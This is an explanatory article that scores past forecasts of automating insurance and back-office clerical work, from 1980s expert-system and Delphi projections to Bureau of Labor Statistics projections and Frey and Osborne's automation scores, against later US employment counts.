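# How Accurate Past Predictions of Automating Insurance and Back-Office Work Turned Out to Be

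## The work, the three technologies and how a forecast is scored

A company's back office processes records and transactions away from customers, in tasks such as data entry, billing, policy changes and claims paperwork. Insurers have large back offices. In the mid-1960s, 70 to 75 percent of US insurance carriers' employees did office work, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics survey *Impact of Office Automation in the Insurance Industry*. By then some experts had predicted that computers would displace large numbers of clerks. Researchers, software vendors, consultants and executives have since made similar predictions about insurers, back offices in general, and business process outsourcing (BPO), in which a firm pays another company, often abroad, to run its back-office or customer-service work.

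Since the 1980s, most predictions about automating insurance and back-office work have concerned expert systems, robotic process automation or, more recently, AI agents. Judging how accurate those predictions were takes some knowledge of the work.

### One policy, from application to claim

Clifford, Jarke and Lucas were building software for a large US insurer when they described how it handled life insurance applications in *Designing Expert Systems in a Business Environment* (1985). A sales agent and a customer filled in an application and sent it to a regional office, where clerical staff coded part of it into a computer. The application then went to an underwriter, who decided whether to insure the applicant, and on what terms and at what price.

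The underwriter first chooses what else to find out, using sources such as the database in which US insurers record the applicants they reject, a medical examination, a report from the applicant's doctor, a credit and community investigation, a driving record and, for very large policies, a tax return. Each costs money and delays the answer, and a slow insurer loses customers. Much of the choice follows thresholds of age and policy size. When the file is complete, the underwriter adds up points for each medical condition from a guide that the company's actuaries and doctors maintain, and the total determines the applicant's premium category. The underwriter uses judgment when risks combine. For example, the insurer rejected applicants who had a history of mental problems and were also unemployed, though neither fact scored high alone. It rejected about 5 percent of applications outright.

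Next the insurer issues the policy, which means computing the premium, creating a record and sending out the documents. Software took over much of this work early. An underwriter writing for IRMI, an insurance publisher, remembered "policy typists" typing the main page of each policy by hand until 1978, when an in-house system began to calculate premiums and produce the documents. The underwriters there worried that management would automate their jobs next.

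Over the years a customer may change the beneficiary or the amount of cover, cancel the policy, or ask to have it reinstated. O*NET OnLine's *Insurance Claims and Policy Processing Clerks*, the US Labor Department's description of the job, lists the resulting tasks: reading the letter to see what needs changing, entering the data, recalculating the premium, and telling the agent and the accounting department.

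The last step is claims handling, which means checking a request for payment under a policy and deciding what to pay. A clerk checks that the form is complete, asks for any missing information and sends the file on for payment or investigation. In life insurance, a claims examiner looks into the cause of death, paying special attention to accidents because most life insurers pay extra for accidental deaths. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators* lists harder duties found across the industry: deciding whether the policy covers the loss, detecting fraud and negotiating settlements.

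Most of these steps are clerical, and judgment is needed mainly to classify unusual applicants and settle doubtful claims. But job titles match this division only loosely, so a forecast about clerical work is not quite the same as a forecast about clerks. Underwriters spend time looking things up in manuals, while clerks also check coverage and approve reinstatements. Among clerks who answered the Labor Department's question, 53 percent said they made decisions every day.

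### Expert systems, RPA and AI agents

An expert system is a program that reaches or recommends a decision by applying rules, mostly in if-then form, drawn from human specialists. These systems spread in the 1980s, and PropertyCasualty360 (2001), an insurance trade publication, still ranked them as the most commercially successful kind of AI.

An expert system needs written rules, and getting them was slow. Clifford and colleagues met with one senior underwriter for six months before they wrote any code. They relied on a single expert because designers then agreed that they could not build a system if they had to settle disagreements between experts. They left out the largest policies, which a committee underwrote, and doctors' reports, which were often handwritten. The resulting program only chose what information to request. It did about as well as the expert on eight test applications,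 which is an encouraging result from a very small test.

Siegel, who built expert systems, made the more general point in an interview with The Actuary (1988) that experts usually cannot correctly state the rules they use. The appeal of expert systems was that they could apply rules too complicated for people. An underwriter can remember to order a medical examination for anyone over 40 who wants more than $100,000 of cover. But a rule that also accounts for family history, the cost of the examination and the agent's track record is unwieldy for someone handling 30 cases a day.

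Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that follows fixed steps through existing programs' screens, copying and entering data as a clerk would. The RPA wave ran from about 2012 to 2021. If a customer moves house, an RPA robot can copy the new address from a web form into the policy system and then into the billing system. It needs tidy input, steps that do not vary and stable screens. When a supplier redesigns a screen, someone has to reconfigure the robot. RPA's main appeal was its low cost. The computer scientist van der Aalst, in *Process Mining and RPA*, called it "the poor man's workflow management solution", because a firm can keep its old systems unchanged and automate routine work that would not justify the cost of a conventional software project.

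An AI agent is a system built on a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to interpret and produce language) that uses tools to carry out a task of several steps with limited supervision. Companies began trying agents on office work in about 2023. An agent needs the model, access to the company's systems and a way to catch its mistakes. It does not need a specialist to spell out every rule, and it can work from a rambling letter, whereas an RPA robot needs a form. This extends automation to tasks that the older software mostly left to people. *What history tells insurance about AI*, published by Insurance Business, lists reading and summarising documents, assessing risk and drafting correspondence among them.

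### Exposure, adoption, labour saved and headcount

Exposure is the share of a job's tasks or time that a technology could in principle take over or speed up. It is the easiest measure to estimate and the least closely tied to how many people companies employ.

Adoption is the share of organisations that use the technology at all, even in a single trial in one department. Scaled use is a stricter measure, which requires use across much of an organisation's work. Surveys set the threshold for it differently, which matters a good deal for surveys of RPA. Labour saved is the fall in the work that each policy, claim or payment takes. Companies often express it in full-time equivalents (FTEs), whether or not anyone leaves. One FTE is the work of one full-time employee. Headcount is the number of people employed, and it depends as much on the workload (the amount of work to be done) as on the labour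 each item takes.

A forecaster can get three of these right and miss the fourth. Suppose the insurers of a small country employ 1,000 clerks, who each process 5,000 policy changes a year, 5 million in total. In 2015 a consultant makes four forecasts for 2020.

| Quantity | Forecast for 2020 | Outcome in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: share of clerks' tasks the software could do | 60% | 60% |
| Adoption: share of insurers using it | 80% | 80% |
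| Labour per policy change | down 20% | down 20% |
| Headcount | down 200, to 800 | unchanged, at 1,000 |

The consultant assumed a constant workload, but the number of policy changes grew by a quarter, to 6.25 million. Each clerk now handles 6,250 of them, so the insurers still need 1,000 clerks. The software vendor can truthfully advertise 250 FTEs saved, since the work would have taken 1,250 people at the old pace, even though the number of clerks on the payroll has not changed.

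The labour figure is also far below 48 percent, the product of 60 percent exposure and 80 percent adoption, because insurers in this country automated only some of the tasks they could have, and clerks still check the output and handle exceptions.

Something similar happened with the first office computers. By early 1963, about ten years after computers entered private industry, insurers with 80 percent of the industry's employment had installed them. Yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the industry's total employment rose about 32 percent between 1954 and 1964, much faster than in the rest of the nonfarm economy. The total includes sales staff, so it is only a rough guide to office jobs. Still, someone who correctly forecast quick adoption would have been wrong to infer that the industry would shrink.

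### Scoring a forecast

A forecast can be scored only if it states what will change, by how much and by when. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of jobs for claims adjusters, appraisers, examiners and investigators will fall by 21,800, from 389,700 in 2025 to 367,900 in 2035. The 1980s talk about artificial intelligence mostly lacked these details. PropertyCasualty360 recalled that it left the impression that there would be "little need for human intervention in most business decision processes", but gave no date and no measure of "little". The magazine reported little change in insurers' staffing by 2001, apart from the growth of their IT departments. This is evidence against the impression, but the size of the error can't be calculated.

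For forecasts that do allow one, the basic measure is the realised share:

realised share = change that had happened by the forecast's date ÷ change predicted

If there are 378,800 claims jobs in 2035, the loss is 10,900 against a predicted 21,800, so the realised share is 50 percent. If the count instead rises by 10,900, to 400,600, the realised share is minus 50 percent.

That minus sign marks an error of direction. In an error of size, the share is positive but above or below 100 percent. A loss of 32,700 jobs, for example, would give 150 percent. In an error of timing, the predicted change happens early or late. If the count reached 367,900 only in 2042, the projection would have been half right in 2035 and fully right seven years later. In 2035 nobody could distinguish this from an error of size, so a forecaster with a poor score can always say that the change is still coming. The fair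 approach is to score the forecast at its stated date and record any later arrival separately.

Dividing by the predicted change is a deliberately harsh test. A count of 378,800 is only 3 percent above the projected level, but assuming no change would have missed by the same 10,900 jobs. The measure is unreliable when the predicted change is tiny, since a forecast of a 1 percent fall scores 500 percent if the actual fall is 5 percent. Some published forecasts can be scored only on direction. O*NET OnLine gives the 2024–2034 outlook for insurance clerks, of whom there were 256,700 in 2024, as "Decline (-1% or lower)", which sets no lower limit.

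### Missing comparisons, changing categories and famous forecasts

Even a well-formed forecast with a good official count behind it can mislead, because nobody can observe what employment would have been without the technology. That number was 1,250 clerks in the invented country, but for a real country it is a guess.

In *Technological change and employment*, written for the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 1987, Mark looked back on the predictions of the mid-1950s and found that the number of clerical workers had kept rising. From 1972 to 1986 it rose 40 percent, from 14.3 million to 20.1 million, while total US employment rose 33 percent. Mark attributed the increase to a growing volume of clerical work, to computers making affordable the reports that managers used to do without, and to new jobs such as keypunch operator. This explanation is plausible, but it does not show how many clerks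 there would have been without computers. Mark accepted that one cannot precisely isolate and measure even an innovation's contribution to productivity growth.

Hits, like misses, can have causes other than the technology. Over those 14 years the number of machine operators and similar factory workers fell by 14 percent. A forecaster of factory automation could have claimed this as a success, but Mark attributed part of the fall to the 1981–82 recession. A realised share measures whether the predicted change happened, not whether the technology caused it, which is usually harder to establish.

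Statisticians also redraw occupational categories. The US government changed its classification in 1983, in the middle of the period Mark studied. To compare the start and end of the period, Mark moved cashiers back to the clerical group and accountants to the professional group, but warned that strictly comparable figures did not exist after the change. Even unchanged categories can fit an industry badly. About 13 percent of the adjusters, examiners and investigators in the claims figures work for the federal government, and the official clerk category includes underwriting assistants, whom a forecaster writing about "underwriting" might well have had in mind. A forecast about insurers can therefore look more or less accurate than it was, depending on which workers are counted.

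People remember and quote dramatic forecasts, and they keep quoting the ones that failed badly for longest. Mark described experts on both sides in the 1980s, some expecting thousands of workers to suffer and others expecting technology to create more jobs than it eliminated. Collecting only the alarming predictions would make that decade's forecasters look worse than they were. The evidence on outcomes is also skewed. Insurance Business argues that job losses are visible and concentrated, while job creation is diffuse and hard to trace to a cause. Secrecy may skew the evidence the other way by hiding successes. Clifford and colleagues noted that most real progress on business expert systems took place on confidential projects, which made results difficult to publish.

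This matters most to anyone who wants to start a new forecast from a base rate, meaning how often past forecasts of the same kind came true. A base rate is only as reliable as its reference class, the set of past cases judged similar enough to the new one to be counted. If that set consists of famous failures, the base rate will be low whatever the true record was.

Documents from vendors and consultants need separate handling. Siegel's statement to The Actuary that an expert system would in many cases be cheaper and more efficient than people is good evidence of what sellers were promising in 1988, but not of what buyers got. McKinsey's *Transforming the talent model in the insurance industry* forecast that automation would cut the need for basic cognitive skills, such as data input, by 15 percent through 2030. It is a record of a prediction about skills, and McKinsey's confidence in it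 does not count toward its score. Forecasts about jobs are scored against official counts wherever those exist. Such counts rarely exist for adoption or for the hours that one system saved in one company. The only figure available may then come from the company or vendor, and it deserves less weight than a census or payroll count.

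## Forecasting models and expert panels of the 1980s, checked against employment in 2000

By the 1980s, earlier predictions of clerical job losses had already proved wrong. When companies began installing office computers in the mid-1950s, some experts predicted that they would displace large numbers of clerks and close off job opportunities for millions. The number of clerks kept rising. In 1980, after 25 years of rapid growth in computing, the United States still had more people keeping books by hand than working in all the computer occupations combined, according to Mark.

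Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, reviewed these trends and the main forecasts of the day. The two economists, at the W. E. Upjohn Institute for Employment Research in Michigan, found that clerks had gone from just under one in ten US workers in 1940 to one in five in 1980. To explain such changes they used an identity:

clerical jobs = total jobs × sum over industries of (industry's share of total jobs × clerks' share of that industry's jobs)

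Labour-saving office machines should lower the staffing ratio, which is the share of an industry's jobs held by clerks. The country gained about 4 million clerical jobs between 1972 and 1982. Hunt and Hunt attributed about 3 million of them to the growth of the whole economy, 600,000 to the concentration of clerks in fast-growing industries, and at most 450,000 to rising staffing ratios. In finance the ratio fell, possibly because of computers, but growth added more than six times as many clerical jobs as the falling ratio removed.

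So anyone who forecast a large loss of clerical jobs had to expect the staffing ratio to reverse and fall steeply. By the early 1980s that was easier to believe, because microprocessors had made computers small and cheap, and because clerical employment had fallen between 1981 and 1982, during a deep recession, for the first time in about 25 years.

### The Georgia Tech forecast

In 1984, J. David Roessner and a ten-person team at the Georgia Institute of Technology produced the most detailed forecast for insurance, projecting clerical employment in banking and insurance to 2000 for the US Department of Labor. Hunt and Hunt describe the method and main results.

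The team first forecast the technology, and expected two breakthroughs to matter most in the 1990s. The first was machines that read documents or recognised speech, which would spare people from keying in text and data. The team expected these machines to be in widespread use by 1992, with a market of about $4 billion. Artificial intelligence would follow, with "self-generating" software by 1998.

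The team then put its technical assumptions to eight insurance officials and eight bankers in a Delphi exercise, a method in which forecasters repeatedly poll experts independently to reach a consensus. This one had two rounds, and Hunt and Hunt noted that Delphi studies usually have more rounds and more than eight experts. The Life Office Management Association had suggested all the insurance panellists, so the panel may have represented life insurers better than the rest of the industry. The team later checked its own results against the experts' estimates of the mix of jobs their industries would need in future.

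Next the team divided clerical work into six functions: input, processing, output, data base, communications and monitoring. Typing a letter and keying in a claim both counted as input, so the scheme did not depend on the machines of the day. The team relied largely on judgment to decide which functions each job involved, and grouped similar jobs into clusters. It used published sources, a few interviews and some questionnaires to estimate how clerks divided their time.

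Team members then estimated how much time the new technology would save in each cluster, discussed their answers and estimated again until the numbers settled. For the insurance workload, they drew a straight line through the past growth of value added, which is an industry's output minus what it buys from other industries. Their most likely scenario was:

| Insurance | 1980 | 1985 | 1990 | 1995 | 2000 |
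|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, in thousands of clerks at 1980 productivity | 924 | 1,024 | 1,124 | 1,225 | 1,324 |
| Labour saved per unit of work | 0% | 7.07% | 18.28% | 36.30% | 57.09% |
| Clerks needed, in thousands | 924 | 952 | 919 | 780 | 568 |

In 2000, insurers would need 1,324,000 clerks at the old pace. But each unit of work would take 57.09 percent less labour, reducing the number needed to 568,000, which is 356,000 fewer than in 1980.

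The team also gave an average annual productivity gain, which for 1995–2000 was 4.158. This is the number of percentage points of 1980 labour saved each year, (57.09 − 36.30) ÷ 5. Going from 63.70 to 42.91 percent of 1980 labour in five years means that output per clerk grows by 48 percent. That is about 8 percent a year compounded, rather than an ambitious but possible 4 percent. The same calculation gives 1.5 percent a year for 1980–85 and 2.6 percent for 1985–90.

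Nearly all the predicted loss falls in the 1990s, since insurers would still need 919,000 clerks in 1990. If output per clerk had kept growing at 2.6 percent a year after 1990, the same workload would have taken about 837,000 clerks in 2000, a loss of 87,000 instead of 356,000. Most of the predicted loss therefore depends on faster growth in output per clerk during the 1990s, when the team expected the breakthroughs it predicted to take effect.

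### Insurance clerks in 2000

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2000 National Industry-Specific Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* show that insurance carriers, the companies that issue the policies, had 653,740 office and administrative support workers, 45 percent of their 1,451,360 employees. The *Estimates* show another 386,210 at insurance agents, brokers and service firms, for a total of 1,039,950.

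That total leaves out claims adjusters, examiners and investigators, whom government statisticians had moved to business and financial occupations by 2000. Hunt and Hunt used categories that counted insurance adjusters as clerical workers. The two parts of the industry employed 163,940 adjusters, examiners and investigators, and adding them back raises the total to 1,203,890.

The Georgia Tech team had predicted a loss of 356,000 clerical jobs. The number of clerks instead rose by 116,000 without the adjusters and by 280,000 with them, so the realised share of the predicted loss was minus 33 percent or minus 79 percent. The industry had about twice as many clerks as the team forecast. A forecast of no change from 1980 would have been much closer.

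This score depends on whether the 924,000 insurance clerks that Hunt and Hunt count in 1980 include people at agencies and brokers, which they do not specify. If the count covers carriers alone, the comparable figure for 2000 is 773,990 with adjusters, a loss of 150,000 and a realised share of 42 percent (76 percent without the adjusters). The forecast would then have been wrong about the size of the change but not its direction. This reading is probably wrong, because 924,000 would be 64 percent of everyone the carriers employed in 2000, when office staff and adjusters together made up 53 percent.

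The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's *2000 EEO-1 Aggregate Report for Insurance Carriers* lists 434,399 office and clerical workers, well below 568,000. Using this count could make the forecast look too cautious, but it covers only employers that report to the commission and excludes agencies and brokers.

The predicted fall had not happened by 2007 either. A national table from that year, *Insurance Carriers and Related Activities (524)*, lists 921,670 office and administrative support jobs under new industry codes, roughly the 1980 level and 354,000 above the forecast for 2000.

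Without a measure of the workload, we can't say how much of the forecast error came from labour savings and how much from workload. If the workload grew to 1.4 times its 1980 level, as forecast, labour per unit of work fell only 9 to 21 percent by 2000, instead of the forecast 57 percent. If the 57 percent saving did happen, the workload must have grown to between 2.6 and 3 times its 1980 level. The actual figures probably lie between these two cases, with errors in both forecasts.

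The team was also wrong about which jobs would shrink. It expected technology to affect every kind of clerk about equally, so that in 2000 a unit of insurance work would take 39 to 47 percent of its 1980 time in every cluster. Roessner acknowledged that this might surprise readers, but explained that if one kind of work lagged, developers would move to close the gap. The next table shows the team's percentages as numbers of clerks, alongside the nearest official job titles for carriers, agencies and brokers combined.

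| Thousands of insurance clerks | 1980 | Forecast for 2000 | Count in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and computation | 141 | 85 | 65 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 90 | 58 | 128 |
| Clerical supervisors | 51 | 34 | 74 |
| Receptionists and telephone operators | 13 | 8 | 31 |

Matching jobs by title is rough. The bookkeeping count, for example, combines bookkeeping, billing and payroll clerks. But the differences are large. Bookkeeping jobs fell by more than the team expected, while the other three groups grew.

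The insurance industry also employed 233,990 customer service representatives in 2000, more than a fifth of its office staff. Their work is not strictly back-office work. Excluding them and the adjusters leaves 805,960 office workers, 118,000 fewer than in 1980. That would be a third of the predicted loss, and about the best case for the forecast as a prediction about back offices. Some of the clerks of 1980 must have dealt with customers too, so the real fall was smaller. If adjusters are counted as back-office staff, there was no fall.

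For banking, the team forecast a drop from 1,100,000 clerks in 1980 to 824,000 in 2000, although the workload would grow by 82 percent. This forecast is not scored here because that would require a count of bank clerks in 2000 under the 1980 definition, and the insurance figures show how much a mismatched definition can change the result.

### Government projections, an input-output model and a trend line

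The Bureau of Labor Statistics was much less pessimistic in its *Occupational Employment Projections To 1995* (1983). Its analysts forecast the whole economy, used a model of 156 sectors to work out what each industry would have to produce, and estimated how many workers that would take. They then divided each industry's workers among occupations using recent staffing ratios, which they adjusted by judgment where they expected technology to change them.

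Hunt and Hunt calculated from the underlying data that the Bureau expected clerical jobs to grow from 18.7 million in 1982 to 23.7 million in 1995, an increase of 26.5 percent, compared with 28.1 percent for all jobs. General growth would add 5.25 million clerical jobs and changes in the mix of industries 0.29 million, while falling staffing ratios would remove 0.59 million. Clerks were the only major occupational group for which the Bureau reversed the existing trend in the staffing ratio. Its forecasts for individual clerical occupations varied more than those in the Georgia Tech forecast. The number of data entry operators would fall by 11 percent, while insurers and other employers would need 43 percent more claims clerks.

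The Bureau later checked its next projections, for 1984 to 1995. Veneri (1997), in *Evaluating the 1995 occupational employment projections*, reported an error of 8.3 percent for the clerical group. The Bureau had correctly projected that many clerical occupations would grow slowly or decline as computers spread, but several large ones grew faster than it expected.

The Bureau's 8.3 percent error is much smaller than Georgia Tech's, but it is an error in the level of employment, and the Bureau had projected slow growth. If it had projected 10 percent growth and ended up 8.3 percent below the true figure, actual growth would have been 20 percent, for a realised share of 200 percent. So the Bureau got the direction right but was probably well off on the amount of growth. Like the Georgia Tech team, it expected automation to hold back clerical jobs more than it did.

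Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin of New York University published their forecast in 1984. They used an input-output model, which records what each industry buys from every other and so can show how a change in final demand or technology affects output and jobs across the economy. They changed the labour requirements by hand to reflect computers, robots and office equipment. In the version that Hunt and Hunt reviewed, clerical jobs were projected to fall from 18.0 million in 1982 to 17.8 million in 1995, while total employment was projected to rise by 34 percent.

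The clerical result depends heavily on typing. Leontief and Duchin assumed that word processors would cut typing labour by 80 percent, making each typist five times as productive, and that 70 percent of typists would have one by 1990. They also assumed that easier typing would create no lasting extra work. One source they cited, a trade magazine article, reported output gains of 500 to 1,000 percent, while others found labour savings of 20 to 50 percent. They chose a figure in line with the magazine article, and Hunt and Hunt could find no explanation for the choice.

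The model also assumed that productivity could grow only through computer-based technology. Farming gained little from computers, so the model projected 46 percent more farm workers by 1995, which nobody believed. Hunt and Hunt argued that this made the results misleading for policy, because they were compared with a world that could never exist.

Leontief and Duchin predicted a loss of only 246,000 clerical jobs, too small a change for a meaningful realised share, and clerical employment rose instead. By 1986, Mark counted 20.1 million clerical workers, on a slightly different definition. A better measure of Leontief and Duchin's prediction is that their figure was 6.4 million below the 24.2 million clerks there would have been if clerical work had kept its share of all jobs. The Bureau, which expected the same final demand, allowed for a loss of only about 0.3 million from industry mix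 and staffing ratios together.

Matthew Drennan of Columbia University used a simpler method, which he called "more of the same", for six office industries, including banking and insurance. He assumed that after the recession each industry would return to its 1969–79 growth rate, and that occupational shares would keep changing as they had from 1970 to 1978. Clerks' share of jobs in these industries had fallen from 43 to 40 percent. He projected that by 1990 it would fall to 37 percent, but that the number of clerks would rise from 3.1 million in 1978 to 4.2 million, or to 3.9 million if productivity grew half a percentage point a year faster.

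Drennan's forecast of growth in clerical jobs was right for insurance, but the pace looks too fast. Drennan's figures imply that clerical jobs across the six industries would grow by 2.5 percent a year. Between 1980 and 2000, the number of insurance clerks grew by 0.6 percent a year excluding adjusters, or 1.3 percent including them. Clerical jobs may have grown more slowly in insurance than in the other five industries, so this is only a partial check. Still, extending a trend came closer to the outcome in insurance than a detailed forecast of technology did.

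### Two factors, and a small circle of forecasters

Porter (1987), in *A Two-Factor Model of the Effects of Office Automation on Employment*, treated office employment as depending on which of two effects is stronger. Automation lets fewer people do a given amount of work, but cheaper information also makes offices want more of it. Porter's Delphi panel predicted modest declines in the office work required, which Porter called "a frightening prospect" for a country that was also losing factory and farm jobs. The summary gives no figure or date for the declines, so only their direction can be checked, and it was wrong through at least 1995.

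The Office of Technology Assessment's *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985) set out the same two factors for Congress, at a time when about 45 million Americans worked in offices. It described the demand for information and rising productivity as the main terms in the "employment equation" and stressed that the result was uncertain. It also included a chapter on offshore office work, which could reduce American clerical jobs without any automation. The report gave a good account of what the outcome depended on, but it is hard to score as a forecast because either a rise or a fall in office employment would have been consistent with it.

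In Porter's case, a model that allowed for growing workload still got the direction of the change in employment wrong. Forecasters using such a model have to estimate how much new work cheaper processing will create, which experts seem to find harder to picture than the labour a machine will save.

These forecasts were also not fully independent of one another. Leontief and Duchin took their final demand from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, with some extra investment in computers. Porter worked on the Office of Technology Assessment report as a contractor from Georgia Tech, and Roessner and Timothy Hunt were among its reviewers. Federal agencies sponsored all three university studies. If several pessimistic forecasts were made at about the same time with shared data and people, a base rate that counts each as a separate failure will overstate the evidence.

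### Hunt and Hunt's objections

Hunt and Hunt had published most of the reasons to doubt these forecasts by 1986. Their main objection was that Roessner, like Leontief and Duchin, assumed that office work would be revolutionized but customers would not react. If clerical labour became that much cheaper, insurers and banks would compete on price, sell more, and invent products that had been too expensive to administer. Each policy or account would probably also involve more information, as had been happening for years. But Roessner projected the same workload however much labour his technology saved.

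They also argued that he had allowed too little for slippage. Machines break down, some workers wait for others, and companies have to pay for installation, training, maintenance and software. Word processors encourage people to ask for more drafts. Hunt and Hunt found that published claims of large savings came mostly from trade journals. Measured productivity in finance and insurance showed no clear benefit from 15 years of unusually heavy investment.

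Roessner (1985), in *Market Penetration of Office Automation Equipment; Trends and Forecasts*, described forecasting the spread of new technology as more art than science. He reported that finance, insurance and real estate firms had raised their yearly spending on office machines from $318 million in 1963 to $5.5 billion in 1980. He also cited an estimate by the research firm International Data Corporation that $195 billion of investment in office automation between 1983 and 1987 would save only $110 billion of labour. The rest of the benefit would have to come from faster service and better decisions. Firms that buy equipment for those reasons may spend just as much and still keep their clerks, which makes it harder to forecast job losses from equipment spending.

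The objection to the predicted breakthroughs has held up best. Researchers had already had high hopes for artificial intelligence in the early 1960s, and many experts had expected electronic payments to replace paper by the early 1980s. Hunt and Hunt thought that beyond about ten years forecasters are left with only their enthusiasm, because obstacles such as rival uses for the money or customers who dislike the product become visible only once a technology is in use. Machines were supposed to be reading and listening in place of typists by 1992, but in 2000 insurance agents, brokers and service firms still employed 9,050 data entry keyers and 3,500 word processors and typists. Insurers did install expert systems, but these changed staffing little.

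They also doubted that losses would be spread evenly. In banking, between 1970 and 1978, messengers' share of jobs fell by 60 percent, while computer operators' share rose by 116 percent and tellers' by 15 percent. Clerks as a whole stayed at just under 65 percent of jobs. Such uneven change was unlikely to suddenly become uniform, and in insurance it did not.

Roessner looked so far ahead because governments and schools need time to adjust. Hunt and Hunt replied that a 20-year forecast could not be used to decide which jobs to train people for. They preferred general preparation, such as training more electronics technicians of all kinds. Roessner also warned against basing policy on one study. The disagreement is partly about how much harm a wrong forecast does, and the error in Roessner's forecast does not settle whether early warnings are worth having.

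Their own forecast was that clerical employment would keep growing, at or slightly below the average rate for all jobs. They expected back-office jobs to grow much more slowly than average, customer service jobs to grow at about the average rate or faster, and the number of secretaries to rise. They gave no numbers. Their forecast covered about a decade, so comparing it with employment in 2000 tests it beyond the period they had in mind.

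They were right about the direction of clerical employment, both nationally to 1995 and in insurance to 2000. They were also right that growth would be slower than average in insurance. The industry's clerical employment rose by 13 percent in 20 years, or 30 percent if adjusters are included, while total US employment grew by about 22 percent between 1988 and 2000 alone. The rise in insurance secretaries and the large number of customer service representatives also fit their forecast. They were too optimistic about routine work, where they expected slow growth. Based on a rough match of job titles, the number of insurance bookkeeping clerks fell by more than half, further than even the Georgia Tech team had predicted.

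## Occupation projections and automation scores, checked against job counts

Every year the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment ten years ahead in about 800 occupations, and career counsellors and state governments use the projections for planning. In 2013 two Oxford University researchers published scores for how easily computers could take over each occupation. Both sources list insurance underwriters as a separate occupation, so they are easier to check than the forecasts of the 1980s, which covered broad and shifting groups of clerks.

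### How the Bureau projects an occupation

The Bureau still uses broadly the same method as in 1983. It projects each industry's output, multiplies that by the labour needed per unit, and divides the resulting jobs among occupations by their shares of the industry's staff. Atalay (2020) explains the method in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*, an audit for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia.

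Whether a projection shows an occupation growing or shrinking can depend on one judgment about its share of an industry's staff. Suppose an insurance industry employs 1,000 people, 50 of them underwriters. Over ten years its output grows by 30 percent and output per worker by 10 percent, so it will need 1,182 people. If analysts expect software to cut underwriters' share of the staff from 5 to 4 percent, they project 47 underwriters, a fall of about 5 percent. If they keep the share at 5 percent, they project 59, a rise of 18 percent.

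The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a short reason for each such judgment. For 2024–34, it expected underwriters' share to fall because automated systems would let computers process more applications, and claims adjusters' share to fall because software and AI would automate much of their work. According to the Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, analysts generally adjust for a new technology only where there is convincing evidence of a change, and otherwise assume that technology will advance as it has in the past.

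### Frey and Osborne's scores

In *The Future of Employment*, a 2013 working paper that a journal published in 2017, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne asked only whether computers could do the work of each occupation, leaving out output and demand. With advice from machine-learning experts, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They used these labels, along with ratings of job requirements from O*NET, the Labor Department's database of occupations, to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. The classifier gave each of 702 occupations a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning more automatable. Occupations that demand social perceptiveness, caring for others, originality, negotiation or persuasion tended to score low. Insurance underwriters, who spend much of their time alone at a computer, scored 0.99.

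Frey and Osborne listed manual and finger dexterity among the obstacles to automation, but Atalay points out that across their 702 occupations, jobs that need more dexterity had higher automation scores.

A score of 0.99 means that the classifier gave underwriting a 99% probability of belonging with the occupations labelled automatable. The score measures exposure to automation, not the share of underwriters who will lose their jobs or the share of their tasks that software can do. Frey and Osborne suggested that automation might take a decade or two but gave no firm date. They did not estimate how many jobs would disappear, which also depends on things like wages and regulation.

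Frey and Osborne's best-known result was that 47 percent of US jobs were in occupations at high risk of automation. Many readers took more from the paper than Frey and Osborne claimed. Atalay describes the scores as the probability that an occupation's jobs will be lost to automation within a decade or two. Handel (2022), in *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation*, a study for the Bureau, treats the 47 percent as a forecast fall in the total number of jobs over 20 years. Job counts can test these stronger readings, and whether high-scoring occupations at least grew more slowly than others. They can't show whether a computer could do an underwriter's work.

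### Underwriters since 2012

At about the same time, the Bureau projected that the number of underwriters would fall 6.1 percent, from 106,300 in 2012 to 99,800 in 2022. These figures come from a copy of the Bureau's table in *U.S. Employment Projection Data for the year 2022*, by the GitHub user skokenes (2015). The projection and the score both seemed to point to fewer underwriters.

There were 125,600 insurance underwriters in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Insurance Underwriters*. The projection was for 2022, and it is very unlikely to have been right then, because the number would have had to drop to 99,800 and then rise 26 percent in three years. Measured to 2025, the number rose by 19,300 against a predicted loss of 6,500, a realised share of about minus 300 percent.

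Underwriters also made up about 0.07 percent of total US employment in both 2012 and 2025, while that total grew from 145.7 million to 170.3 million.

Changes in classification probably explain little of this. The Bureau revised its occupational categories in 2010 and again for data from 2019 onward, but underwriters had the same code and title in 2025 as in 2006. Employment grew even though underwriters now enter an applicant's details into a program that recommends cover and a premium, and typically rely on its recommendation for simple products such as car insurance. A larger workload is the obvious explanation, though the job counts alone can't confirm it.

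A few years earlier, the Bureau's appendix *Employment by occupation* (2007) had projected that the number of underwriters would rise from 104,000 in 2006 to 111,000 in 2016. By 2012 the number had risen by about 2,000, and the Bureau then projected a decline, which did not happen.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics still projects a 4 percent decline in underwriters, to 120,800 in 2035, because it expects software to make more underwriting decisions automatically. If that is right, the United States will have 14 percent more underwriters in 2035 than it had in 2012. The 0.99 probability of automation in Frey and Osborne's 2013 paper may still be a fair judgment of what computers could do, but it would have been a very poor guide to employment.

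### Adjusters, clerks and secretaries

The record is more mixed for the other occupations in the 2012 table. The table below compares the Bureau's projections for 2022 with its most recent count for each occupation. The counts are from 2024, except the one for underwriters.

| Thousands of jobs | 2012 | Projected for 2022 | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance underwriters | 106.3 | 99.8 (−6.1%) | 125.6 (+18.2%) |
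| Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | 297.6 | 309.1 (+3.9%) | 356.1 (+19.7%) |
| Auto damage appraisers | 13.5 | 12.8 (−5.3%) | 9.2 (−31.9%) |
| Insurance claims and policy processing clerks | 254.4 | 275.0 (+8.1%) | 256.7 (+0.9%) |
| Customer service representatives | 2,362.8 | 2,661.4 (+12.6%) | 2,814.0 (+19.1%) |
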